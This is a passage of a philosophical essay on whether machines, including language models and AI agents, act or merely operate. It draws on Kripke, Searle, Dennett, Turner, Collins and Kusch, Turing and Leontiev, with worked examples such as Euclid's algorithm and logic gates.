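They illustrate the classes with simulations. The Class I example is a thermostat, and a plot of its response shows only two fixed levels. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. When they drive it with a regular wave, a plot of its output against its input repeats the same loop. For Class III they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity based on its recent activity, and the loop drifts.

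The thermostat is the weakest part of the demonstration. In the simulation, it switches on and off according to a timer that ignores the input, which is not how a thermostat works. Kagan and colleagues say that in Class I one could recover the input from the output, apart from the error. But an ordinary thermostat turns every temperature below the set point into "on", so one could not recover the temperature from its output. They also put on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

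A deeper difficulty is where to draw the line between a memory and a rule. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes, but the equations that govern the change stay the same. If we count the sensitivity as part of the component's memory, its rule is fixed and it belongs in Class II. To put it in Class III, we have to count the sensitivity as part of the rule, and nothing in the circuit marks it as one or the other. The class of a system therefore seems to depend on how someone divides up its variables, whereas Kagan and colleagues wanted a property that doesn't depend on a frame.

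Kagan and colleagues did not test a language model, but the same ambiguity arises for one. While people use a model, its internal numbers normally stay fixed, but the text it has already written affects what it writes next. If that text is a memory, the model is in Class II and cannot be an agent. If the text changes the rule that the model applies to the next word, the model is in Class III. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks in Class III. These networks carry information from one step to the next, but their connections also usually stay fixed after training. Even if a language model is in Class III, that would establish little about whether it is an agent, because a single adaptive electrical component is in Class III too.

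### Why language models may still fall short

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros apply the stricter 2009 conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. A language model lacks individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It generates no norms or goals of its own. It also partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it does not start and sustain its exchanges with people. They describe ChatGPT as a library that talks, which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own.

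The claim that the model lacks asymmetry is easiest to dispute when the model runs as an AI agent. Once someone has given it a goal, it may carry out hundreds of steps without another prompt, and each step changes what it encounters next. Barandiaran and Almendros consider such extensions but don't think they are enough. The claim that the model lacks norms of its own is stronger, because an agent that pays the wrong invoice harms the company, not itself.

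To meet that point, someone might build an AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing and shut down when the money ran out. It would then have something to lose, and its activity would help keep it running. Its builder would still have decided that running out of money should stop it, whereas nobody decided that a bacterium should starve. That difference matters if norms have to arise without a designer. But the 2009 definition describes how a system is organised now. If the agent really maintained itself, it would be hard to say why having a designer should disqualify it, since a child's hunger is her own even if her parents planned her birth.

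## Who decides what a machine is computing

A machine's designer may determine what it computes, which is more basic than giving it goals. People who say that a calculator merely operates usually grant that it adds, and dispute only whether its adding is an action. But addition doesn't appear in the laws that govern the calculator's circuits. If it adds only because of what its makers and users have in mind, then even the operation of adding doesn't belong to the calculator.

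### A definition that can govern or give way

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, discusses a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. The program uses Euclid's method. It divides the first number by the second and keeps the remainder. If the remainder isn't zero, it replaces the first number with the second and the second with the remainder, and divides again. When the remainder reaches zero, it prints the number it last divided by. For 48 and 18 the steps are:

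| Number | Divided by | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 | 12 |
| 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 |

The program prints 6. That is correct, because the only numbers that divide both 48 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6.

Suppose a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers prints 3 when that isn't the right answer. Turner points out that the definition of a greatest common divisor doesn't imply that the program is wrong, though most people would say it is. The definition describes a relation between three numbers, which a mathematician can study without thinking about computers. It becomes a specification only when someone takes it to govern a program. The 3 is then an error, and the programmer fixes the program, not the definition.

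In his other case, someone finds the program written on a piece of paper in a language she doesn't know. She finds a machine that can run it, tries some numbers, and guesses that it calculates greatest common divisors. The same definition is now her theory of what the program does. If the machine returns 3 for 48 and 18, instead of 6, her theory is wrong, so she keeps the program and looks for a better theory. The program might find the largest odd number that divides both, or the largest prime that does. Both theories predict 3. She can test them with 45 and 30, where the first predicts 15 and the second 5.

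The program behaves identically in the two cases and fails to match the same definition. What differs is which of the two the person is prepared to change, as with the shopper's list and the detective's. Turner states the match itself as a formula, in which *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) means that the program prints *z* when someone enters *x* and *y*:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z\;\bigl(P(x,y,z)\rightarrow \mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z)\bigr)$$

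Whatever the program prints must be the greatest common divisor of the numbers entered. No one's attitude can make this true of a program that prints 3 for 48 and 18. An attitude only determines where the fault lies. (Taken literally, the formula is also true of a program that runs forever and prints nothing, so a customer would want a specification that asks for more.)

The program can be an abstract object, about which someone might prove the formula, or a physical process in a particular machine, which someone can only test. The result of any test also depends on the hardware, the operating system and the software that translates the program for the machine. If a programmer has a proof that her program is correct and still sees a 3, she will look for the fault in one of these.

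The same sentence can also change its role during a project. A software company interviews its customers and writes down what it thinks they want. At first this is a theory about the customers, who can correct it. Once everyone agrees on it, the company treats it as a specification, and if the program doesn't match it, the programmers have to correct the program. Turner borrows Wittgenstein's description of such a sentence as one that people have "hardened into a rule".

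Turner finds the same choice in the relation between a physical machine and an abstract description of its states. An engineer can revise the description to fit the machine, or reject the machine for not fitting it. Turner asks which of these we have in mind when we ask what a physical computation is, and leaves the question open. A calculator that shows 85 for 36 + 59 is a faulty adding machine if we hold it to a description of addition, but it isn't computing addition if we have to revise the description to fit what it does.

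Only some people's attitudes can set the standard for what a machine should compute. A visitor to a bank could take "the largest odd common divisor" as the specification for the bank's program and complain when it printed 6, but the bank would have no reason to listen. The obvious candidate for setting the standard is whoever designed the machine.

### Broken adders and working quadders

Saul Kripke argued that a machine malfunctions only relative to what its designer meant it to do. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains the argument, drawing on a 1984 lecture by Kripke and a long footnote in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. In the same way, carrying a one can be the same step in a program whether the machine turns a gear or sends an electric pulse.

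No physical machine gives the right product for every pair of numbers, so doing that can't be what makes a process multiplication. Kripke pointed out that a machine with fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time, since it only needs to store the carry. It can't multiply numbers of any length, because the amount it would have to store grows with the numbers. Real machines also wear out. Burgess imagines a function called "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If the limit is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, every answer that any machine ever gives could fit both multiplication and nultiplication.

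Kripke argues that we can't settle what a machine computes by saying that it would give the product if nothing went wrong. Something goes wrong when the machine fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics describes only what it does. We could call it a malfunctioning multiplier or a malfunctioning nultiplier, and its physical properties don't tell us which it is.

Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applies the point to Kripke's function "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose nobody has ever entered a number above 56 into a calculator, and someone now enters 36 + 59 and sees a 5. The calculator may be a broken adder or a working quadder. Feser stresses that calling the 5 a malfunction assumes that the machine was running the program for addition, which is the question at issue.

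Opening a calculator's case doesn't settle whether it is an adder or a quadder. An ordinary adder uses the same kind of circuit for every column, whereas a quadder needs an extra part to detect large numbers. A calculator without that part would seem to be an adder, but a quadder whose detector had fallen out would look exactly the same. To know whether a part is missing, an engineer has to know what someone meant to build. We rarely notice this because the machines we talk about come from factories and haven't, as Kripke put it, just fallen from the sky.

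One response is that a machine computes the simplest function that fits its behaviour. Nearly everybody would call a device that fell from the sky an adder if it had given ten thousand correct sums. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis answer that some distinctions are natural regardless of human measures, just as a crystal has planes along which it will split. Burgess doesn't find this credible, but he offers no refutation and asks whether Kripke had one.

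In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) replies that the usual account of physical computation can meet Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. An account might, for instance, replace "if nothing goes wrong" with a list of physical conditions, such as a steady voltage and a moderate temperature, and say what the machine would do under them. This works well for conditions outside the machine but is harder to apply to the missing detector, because whether the list should include "with all its parts in place" depends on which parts belong in the machine.

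Kripke's argument shows that a machine can malfunction only relative to a standard. If the designer's intention supplies that standard, we still have to explain what makes it true that the designer intended addition. Burgess remarks that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, whereas you can ask him, and he will say that he is multiplying. He admits that this only raises the question of what makes "multiplying" mean multiplication when he says it, which is the problem of Kripke's book. A language model would also answer, so anyone who relies on a person's reply has to explain why it carries more weight than the model's.

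### The coin machine that went to Panama

People other than the designer can also set the standard. Dennett's example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A coin of the right size, weight and material puts the mechanism into a certain state, and the customer gets a drink. Some worthless metal discs have the same effect. Physics explains both responses equally well, but only accepting the disc counts as a mistake, because the machine's owners want quarters.

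From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. If someone ships one of these machines to Panama and the local Pepsi-Cola franchise installs it to take quarter-balboas, then accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though no part of the machine has changed.

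Dennett thought the change happens when someone selects the machine for its new job. If the franchise holder chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it gets the first one right, even if its counter still includes the American quarters it has accepted. If it reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there is neither right nor wrong until somebody notices that the machine is useful. So the person who adopts a machine can replace the designer's standard, but not with just any standard. The franchise holder could use the machine as a doorstop, but he couldn't make it a detector of forged banknotes merely by deciding that it was one.

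Most philosophers, including Dretske and Searle, whom Dennett names as opponents, would accept all this about a coin machine. But they disagree with him about people, holding that what a person is thinking doesn't depend on what anyone has selected her for. Dennett replied with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her sleeping body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and negotiate with other robots. It may take up projects that its builder would have hated, and another robot may persuade it to abandon her. He argued that if the robot's goals aren't really its own because she built it to serve hers, then ours aren't really our own either, since natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

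Dennett concluded from the comparison that human thoughts get their meaning in the same way as the coin machine's states, and that if two interpretations of a person are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. Many people find this harder to accept than the other conclusion the comparison allows, which is that the robot's goals are as much its own as ours are.

One can also reject the comparison. Burgess contrasts the Jarvik artificial heart, which its inventor designed to pump blood, with a natural heart, which pumps blood though nobody intended it to. In his view, a Darwinian can say what a natural heart does but not what it is *for*. Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight, but held that it still favoured hearts because they pump, not because they thump. That difference doesn't depend on an observer, but it concerns why hearts exist, and the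 two philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation also gives hearts a function they can fail to perform.

### One gate, two functions

The coin machine has one function at a time, which people can change. A simpler device, an electronic gate with two inputs, appears to have two functions at once. Each input is at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

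| First input | Second input | Output | Read with high as 1 | Read with high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

In the fourth column, the result is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. In the last column, the result is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR. Engineers use both codes, which they call positive and negative logic, and nothing in the gate determines which one to use.

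The difference can be greater in a larger circuit. Suppose a calculator holds each number on eight wires, one for each binary digit, and has a circuit that adds two such numbers. Eight binary digits can represent the numbers from 0 to 255, and swapping every 1 with a 0 turns any number *n* into 255 − *n*. When the customer adds 36 and 59, the wires hold 36, 59 and 95 if high means 1. If high means 0, the same voltages stand for 219, 196 and 160. On that reading, the circuit has added 219 and 196, added one more to get 416, and subtracted 256 because eight digits can't represent 416. (The extra one comes from the carry into the first column, where a low voltage now means 1.) The circuit is an ordinary adder only on the first reading, because on the second it adds one too many for every pair of numbers.

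The customer doesn't need to worry about this, because the keys and the display bear numerals she can read. Those numerals, which are also a human convention, connect the voltages with 36, 59 and 95, so the second reading doesn't help total her bill.

### Searle's wall

Devices like the gate support Searle's conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that computation is *observer-relative*, meaning that a thing computes only in relation to someone who uses or interprets it. Searle compared computers with carburettors, which can also be made of many materials but have to produce a particular physical effect. People have seriously said that a computer, though not a carburettor, could be made out of pigeons, because a computer needs only something that we can treat as 0s and 1s.

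Searle drew two conclusions from this. The first is that everything is a computer under some description. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. The second, which he thought went deeper, is that 0s and 1s are not physical features. We could discover an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only if someone used it or regarded it as one. Likewise, we might find a pattern in the brain that matched a program, but calling the pattern a computation would add an interpretation from outside.

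Some people admit that a computer doesn't really multiply six by eight, but say that it really does manipulate 0s and 1s, and that enough of these manipulations amount to multiplying. Searle answered that the 0s and 1s depend on an interpreter just as much as the multiplication does. An AND gate supports his point, since its circuit contains high and low voltages, and someone has to decide what they represent before the circuit counts as computing AND.

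If programs exist only relative to an observer, it seems odd that they explain so much, a problem Searle himself raised. For example, we say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. Searle thought such explanations work by referring to the hardware together with its programmer's intentions. He compared them to explaining why a book starts with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*.

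Searle argued that a calculator's addition depends entirely on other people, but he did not extend this to a person who does long division on paper. She consciously follows the rules, and her following them explains what she writes. Searle held that the procedure is intrinsic to her in a way that it isn't to a machine that only behaves *as if* it were following rules.

### How much the observer can choose

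The wall is the easiest part of the argument to answer. Someone could find Euclid's program in it by labelling three of its successive states "remainder 12", "remainder 6" and "remainder 0". But if the input had been 45 and 30, the program would have gone through the remainders 15 and 0 and printed 15. Nobody can enter those numbers into the wall, and the labels cover only the states that occurred. Philosophers such as David Chalmers therefore require more of a mapping between program and object: each state must cause the next, and a different input must lead to the states that the program prescribes for it.

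Searle had already conceded that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thought this would make no difference to his deeper point. The gate gives him some support, since both readings of it fit its causes and cover every possible input. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) similarly argues that even on stricter definitions, very simple devices carry out several different procedures at once, although it doesn't follow that every object carries out every procedure.

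Having several readings may be less serious than it seems. Suppose the gate controls a vault door with two keys. Each input is high when its key is turned, and the door opens when the output is high. On one reading, the door opens if the first key *and* the second are turned. On the other, it stays shut if the first *or* the second is unturned. Both readings describe the same behavior. The gate's effect on the door is definite, and an observer decides only how to describe it.

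The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's general, mechanistic account of computation doesn't require the 1s and 0s to mean anything. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of or what they may stand for. The gate fits this definition because it gives a high output for two high inputs and a low output otherwise. The wall doesn't, because no part of it has the function of transforming states according to a rule. The account also allows for malfunctions, since a mechanism can fail to perform its function.

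On Piccinini's account, an artefact gets its function from what it contributes to the goals of the people who make and use it. The account therefore relies on people outside the machine, like Kripke's designer and Dennett's franchise holder. The function is still objective in the sense that an observer can be wrong about it. A plank belongs to Smith because of what people have done and agreed, which no examination of the wood would reveal, but an onlooker who thinks it belongs to Jones is mistaken. Similarly, it can be a fact that a calculator is for adding, whatever a particular observer thinks, even though that fact is not about the calculator alone.

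Nir Fresco, who contrasts objective with subjective computation, rejects the claim that every object computes every program. He accepts that some systems have more than one correct computational description, but he denies that this makes computation relative to an observer. He holds that the way a system processes information determines, at least to a large extent, which computation it performs. His view is more persuasive for a warehouse robot than for a pocket calculator. The calculator takes in information through keys and presents it on a display, and both depend on a reader who knows the numerals. The robot has a sensor that measures its battery and a motor that drives it to the charger. The battery and the motor determine what the "battery low" signal between them does, and nobody has to read it.

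Shagrir goes further towards Searle than either of them. He thinks being a computer is partly a matter of perspective, and that we decide to describe the brain as one because we want to explain how it performs tasks that involve representing things. Equations also describe a washing machine, but we seldom want to explain how it works in terms of representation. Yet he denies that what the brain represents must therefore be a matter of perspective too. The positions on a chess computer's board depend on our interpretation, but it doesn't follow that a person's belief about the president does.

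### What this leaves open about action

Even if Searle is right that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, a machine could still have purposes of its own. He held that brains, too, compute only if someone interprets them that way, and also that people have real intentions. If people can have intentions even though their brains compute only under an interpretation, then the same fact about a machine can't by itself rule out its having intentions. To rule those out, Searle had another argument, which he said was different from the one about computation, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a program and doesn't understand a word.

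An animal can have ends of its own even when people have assigned it a function. Trainers decide what counts as good guiding for a guide dog, and a dog that drags its owner towards dropped food has failed by their standard, but it still wants the food. If an assigned function stops a machine from having ends of its own, there must be some further reason.

Even if it is an objective fact that the gate in the vault computes AND, it does not follow that the gate acts. It has no reason for computing AND and is not aware of doing so. Stomachs objectively digest food, but nobody concludes from this that digesting is an action. Shagrir distinguishes mental calculation, which a person controls and is largely aware of, from the computation that scientists ascribe to her brain. The clerk is calculating in the first sense when she works out her total. Her neurons may or may not be computing in the second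 sense, but if they are, they presumably also do so while she dreams.

The view that a machine's designer sets the standard for its correct operation faces a new problem when the designer is also a machine. Suppose a teacher asks an AI agent for a program that simplifies fractions. The agent's program includes a routine that finds greatest common divisors, a comment stating what the routine should return, and a test that checks that it returns 6 for 48 and 18. The first version of the routine returns 3. The agent fixes the routine without changing the comment or the test, and the teacher never looks at the code.

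The teacher's purpose partly explains why the 3 was wrong, since with a 3 the program would have turned 18/48 into 6/16 when she wanted 3/8. But her purpose doesn't require a routine for greatest common divisors. The agent could have satisfied her just as well by dividing both numbers by small primes until no prime divided both. The people who trained the agent wanted it to write correct programs, but they never considered this one. If somebody took the definition to govern this routine, as Turner requires, the agent is the only candidate left.

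The repair alone doesn't prove that it did. Some computer memories correct a damaged digit by comparing it with stored check digits, and no one credits them with an attitude towards the check digits. The evidence would be stronger if the same agent, asked to document an old program that the school couldn't afford to change, kept the code and rewrote the comment. It would then be treating one definition as a specification and another as a theory, depending on the work's purpose. A sceptic can say that this too is only a more complicated operation, whose standard comes from the teacher's request. But the sceptic would then have to explain how a request about fractions, from someone who may never have heard of Euclid, made 3 the wrong answer for 48 and 18.

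## Tasks that can be described as operations or as actions

If the teacher had hired a programmer instead of using an AI agent, she might have received the same routine, with the same comment and test. Most people would say the programmer acted in writing it. If the agent did not act, the task can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. Doing the same task can be an action for a person and an operation for a machine, as when the clerk and the calculator each add 36 and 59. But people have handed sums over to machines far more readily than apologies. What makes a task easy to hand over, and does the machine then take over the action or only the behaviour?

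### The golf swing and the love letter

The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch (1999) thought that whether a task can be described as an operation or as an action depends on how the behaviour is supposed to vary. In *The Shape of Actions*, they call an action *mimeomorphic* if people try, or are content, to carry it out with the same behaviour whenever the situation is the same. One of their examples is swinging a golf club, since a golfer who has found a good swing wants to repeat it exactly, whoever she is playing with. An action is *polimorphic* if the right behaviour varies with social context, as it does in writing a love letter. The same letter sent every Friday will soon stop working as a love letter.

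"Mimeo" refers to copying, as in "mimeograph". The software tester Michael Bolton explains on his site DevelopSense that "poli" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city", because polimorphic actions are both varied and social. Mimeomorphic actions can also vary a little, but people don't care about the differences, such as whether someone fills in a form in black or blue ink.

An outsider can reproduce a mimeomorphic action from the behaviour alone. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute with a greeting. Suppose a visitor who doesn't know what an army is films a soldier saluting and practises until she can make the same movement. She can now produce a salute whenever someone wants one. If she films two neighbours greeting each other and repeats their words to everyone she meets, including a judge in court and a man whose wife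 has just died, people will think she is joking, hostile, mad or foreign. Even though she copies the greeting perfectly, she would need to know when to do something else in order to greet people.

Collins and Kusch held that machines cannot act but can mimic mimeomorphic actions. Golf-club makers, for instance, test clubs with a mechanical arm that swings more consistently than any golfer and doesn't intend to hit anything. The golfer's swing is an action, but an operation can replace it. Automation can therefore succeed only where a mimeomorphic action would achieve what we want.

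A task can be physically difficult without requiring socialisation. *Ways of going on* (1997), which applied the distinction to heart catheters and pacemakers, warned against confusing actions that are too complicated to mechanize with actions that nobody can master without being socialised. *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (2000), Edgar Whitley's review of the book in Times Higher Education, mentions the book's example of a bicycle. Balancing on one is hard to explain but follows mathematical formulas, while riding one through traffic also requires a sense of what other road users expect.

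People can also change which kind of action a task calls for. The book discusses McDonald's and military drill, examples that Whitley found rather obvious. A restaurant chain that trains its staff to greet every customer with the same sentence has made the greeting more like a salute, and a recording could then deliver it. Some customers may feel that nobody has greeted them, but the company has accepted this.

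The classification can be used to identify what a machine can replace, but it doesn't establish that machines can't act, which Collins and Kusch need as a separate claim. As long as machines failed at polimorphic tasks, the two claims supported each other, because the machines' mistakes suggested that they had never understood what they were copying. If a machine succeeded at such a task, Collins and Kusch would have to explain why its success was only mimicry.

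### Logarithms made like pins

In the 1790s the French government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with its plan to divide the right angle into a hundred parts. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, had too few mathematicians for the work. He had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker repeats one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. According to Charles Babbage, who described the project in 1832, five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and later checked the results. Between sixty and eighty clerks, most of whom knew only addition and subtraction, filled in the rest of the tables.

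The clerks used the *method of differences*. The formula *x*² + *x* + 41 gives a simple example:

| *x* | Value | Add this to get the next value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 |

The clerk receives the starting value, 41, the first difference, 2, and an instruction to raise the difference by 2 each time. He never has to square anything. If he writes 54 instead of 53, his next two values will be 62 and 72. A supervisor who has used the formula to work out that the value for *x* = 5 is 71 will know there is a mistake. Logarithms take more columns, because we have to take differences of differences several times to reach a number that stays nearly constant. That number is nearly constant only over a short stretch of the table, so the skilled calculators had to keep supplying new starting numbers.

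A clerk who wrote 61 was acting intentionally under the description "adding 8 to 53", and he could have said that he was doing so without having to observe himself. Under the description "tabulating a formula", he may not have been acting intentionally, since he could do his job without having heard of the formula. He had a purpose, since he was paid, but the mathematicians decided what the number had to be, and the government wanted it for its own plans. The clerk's work therefore largely shared two of the three features that make the calculator's work an operation, an outside standard and an outside purpose.

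Babbage reported that the clerks who knew the least usually made the fewest mistakes. He also saw that a machine could do their part, and designed his Difference Engine to add in columns as they had. De Prony had in effect separated the mimeomorphic part of table-making from the rest. Collins and Thorne describe people who perform such actions as trying to mimic unsocialised mechanisms, a description that would apply to de Prony's clerks even though nobody had yet designed a machine to do their work.

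### Turing's human computer

In 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing published "On Computable Numbers", a "computer" was still a person whose job was to calculate. To find out what such a person could work out by following rules, Turing broke the job into its smallest steps. The computer writes on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. He uses a limited number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. He can take in only a few squares at a glance, just as we have to count to compare two long rows of nines. His next step depends on the symbols in front of him and on his "state of mind", and Turing assumed that only a limited number of these states matter. At each step he changes a symbol or moves to a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind.

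Adding 36 and 59 this way takes two states of mind, "nothing to carry" and "one to carry". In the first state, the computer sees a 6 and a 9, writes a 5, moves left and enters the second state. He then sees a 3 and a 5, writes a 9, and returns to the first state.

Turing knew that "state of mind" was a vague phrase, so he replaced it with a written note. A person doing a computation can stop at any point and forget all about the work, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a man who does only one step at a sitting and so leaves a note after each one. Since the note and the symbols on the paper determine every step, a machine can do the man's work.

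An addition can be divided into steps so small that none of the people carrying them out is adding. Suppose one clerk, working on 36 plus 59, writes the 5 and leaves a note that reads "one to carry, move left". A second clerk later follows the note and writes the 9. Neither has added 36 and 59, and neither needs to know that the marks are part of a sum. Both clerks are still acting, but under the description "writing what I am instructed to write". The action of adding belongs, if to anyone, to whoever arranged for the notes.

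In 1948 Turing made the comparison in the other direction, writing that a man with paper, a pencil and a rubber, subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Such a machine can do the work of any other machine of its kind if it has the right instructions.

### Wittgenstein's remark about Turing's machines

Wittgenstein knew Turing, who had attended his lectures in 1939. In a note from 1947 he wrote that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate".

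The philosopher Stuart Shanker reads this as an objection to the step from a person who follows very simple rules to a machine that follows them, not to Turing's mathematics. Breaking a rule into simpler rules still leaves rules that the person must understand, however little there is to understand. When we say that the clerk works mechanically, we mean that he works without reflection, but he can still give the rule as his reason for writing a 5. A mechanism's movements have causes but no such reason. Shanker argues that a machine that goes through the same steps merely accords with the rules, and that we say it "calculates" only because we began by describing a person.

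One historical reply draws on the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, who stressed that the 1936 analysis is about what a human being can do and doesn't depend on facts about machinery. On this reading, Wittgenstein's remark is Turing's own starting point. Turing's conclusion that a machine could do the human computer's work doesn't require the machine to understand any rules. Shanker's objection applies better to Turing's later writings on whether machines can think.

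The philosopher Juliet Floyd considers the rest of the note, where Wittgenstein says that Turing's point could also be expressed as games, and that the interesting games would be those whose rules lead a player to a nonsensical instruction. Turing's proof similarly involves a machine whose instructions eventually require it to compute what it will write at a certain place and then write that. A player who draws a card that reads "do what you do" is equally stuck, since nothing he does would count as obeying or disobeying it. Floyd takes Wittgenstein to be restating Turing's proof in everyday terms, and with some appreciation. The second half of the note fits her reading better than Shanker's, although Shanker's argument could be sound even if Wittgenstein didn't have it in mind.

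The argument has a weakness, because if every step required the clerk to understand a further rule, he could never begin. Wittgenstein himself held that explanations come to an end and that at some point people follow a rule blindly. When the clerk sees a 6 and a 9 and writes a 5, there may be nothing at that moment to distinguish him from a mechanism. The difference shows in what he can do before and afterwards, such as noticing that he has misread the 9, explaining the step to a beginner, or refusing to continue. If his understanding consists of these abilities and isn't present in each step, the absence of understanding from a machine's steps doesn't prove that the machine lacks it.

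### Changing gear

The Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leontiev used "action" and "operation" for a different contrast, within a single person. In his *activity theory*, an action is something a person does with a conscious goal, and an operation is a routine for carrying out an action, fitted to the conditions. Both are part of a larger activity, which has a motive. In one of his examples, a beater in a hunt frightens animals away so that others who are waiting can catch them. The beater's goal is to frighten the animals and his motive is food. Similarly, the goal of de Prony's clerks was to complete a sum and their motive was wages.

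Leontiev's example of an operation is changing gear. A learner has to attend to the clutch and the lever, and her immediate goal is to get into second gear. After some months, her goal is to climb the hill, and she changes gear without thinking about it. Practice has turned the action into an operation, but an operation can also become an action again. If the lever jams, the driver has to think about the gearbox. Later writers who applied the theory to computers, such as Susanne Bødker, paid particular attention to this reverse change, and they call the interruption that causes it a *breakdown*.

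"Operation" therefore has a different meaning here than in the rest of this discussion, where it means a process whose standard someone else sets. When the experienced driver changes gear, nobody outside has to decide what she is doing or whether it worked. If she gets third instead of second, the mistake is hers, and she can explain it. Anscombe would probably count the gear change as part of her intentional action of driving up the hill.

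Both senses apply when a machine takes over an operation. Leontiev thought that an operation tends sooner or later to become the function of a machine, as gear changing has in automatic cars, but that it still carries out a person's action. He held that when someone solves a problem with a calculator, her action doesn't stop where the calculator begins. Ma later said much the same of the person printing a document.

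A breakdown also shows whose task it is. If the clerk's routine for carrying fails, she goes back over the column herself, but if the calculator fails, the customer has to reach for a pencil because the calculator can't treat the sum as a problem. An AI agent is a less clear case. When a command it has run many times returns an error, it may write several lines about what could be wrong, try something else, and then continue the job. Recovery alone isn't enough to show that the agent has a goal in Leontiev's sense, since ordinary programs have long been able to switch to a second method when the first fails. But in those programs someone foresaw the failure and wrote the second method, whereas the agent may recover from an error that nobody foresaw.

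### A column, a chess move and a letter

The treasurer of a village charity has to add a column of donations. A spreadsheet does this as an operation, totalling whatever is in the cells. The treasurer can do it as an action, and may then notice that one donor appears twice and that someone has typed the year 2026 as an amount. Even if the addition is correct, whether these entries matter depends on what she is doing. The 2026 doesn't belong in the sum if she is totalling the donations, but it does if she is checking the spreadsheet's arithmetic. The spreadsheet can replace her once someone has decided what goes in the column.

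A chess move seems to need more judgement than a sum. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while a program can only search a tree of moves far too large to finish. But a program could win by searching a little further ahead than people can and estimating how good the resulting positions were. Later programs learned by playing millions of games against themselves.

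None of these chess programs copied a grandmaster's behaviour, and grandmasters do not try to play the same game every time. Chess was still easy to hand over to machines because its rules define winning in the same way for every player. Collins describes such games as having exhaustively defined rules. Repeated behaviour therefore seems to matter less than Collins and Kusch's definition suggests. A machine can also take over a task that people do in varied ways, provided that the standard of success stays the same across social settings.

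That standard can change when people play each other. A grandmother sees that she can give checkmate, but her grandson has never won a game and is close to winning this one, so she moves a pawn instead. The move is a blunder in chess terms but just right for playing with her grandson, and she could explain why. A program can also play badly for a child if a parent turns its level down, but then the parent has judged what the occasion requires, and the program has followed a setting.

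No rules determine whether a reply to a letter of condolence succeeds. Suppose a widow has received forty such letters. Thirty-nine are from her husband's former colleagues, and she sends each of them a printed card thanking them for their kindness. Custom allows this, and a firm could print and post the cards for her. The other letter is from her husband's brother, who had not spoken to him for ten years. A printed card would be a cold reply, and a long, warm letter might be dishonest. She might decide to mention a summer the brothers spent together and leave out the quarrel, or to wait a month before replying. The first thirty-nine replies are mimeomorphic and the fortieth is polimorphic, although the task of replying to a letter of condolence is the same in all forty cases. The widow and the people she writes to decide which kind of reply each letter needs.

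### When the machine writes the letter

A language model can now draft the fortieth letter. If the widow gives it the brother's letter and a few sentences about the quarrel, it may well produce something restrained and suitable. If she says that they have since made up, it will write something warmer. Neither a single fixed behaviour nor the visitor with her film of two neighbours could adapt the letter in this way. The claim in *Ways of going on* that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions therefore no longer holds, at least for the wording of letters.

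A defender could say that the machine produced only a text, and that the widow did the polimorphic part when she described the quarrel, read the draft and decided to send it. That is a fair account of many such letters. Bolton mentions another of Collins's ideas, *repair*, people's way of making up for the shortcomings of whoever or whatever they are dealing with. The brother may read tact into a sentence that the model produced because it was common. But repair and the widow's decision to send the draft can't explain everything, because she didn't tell the model which tone suits an estranged brother, and it had to get that from somewhere else.

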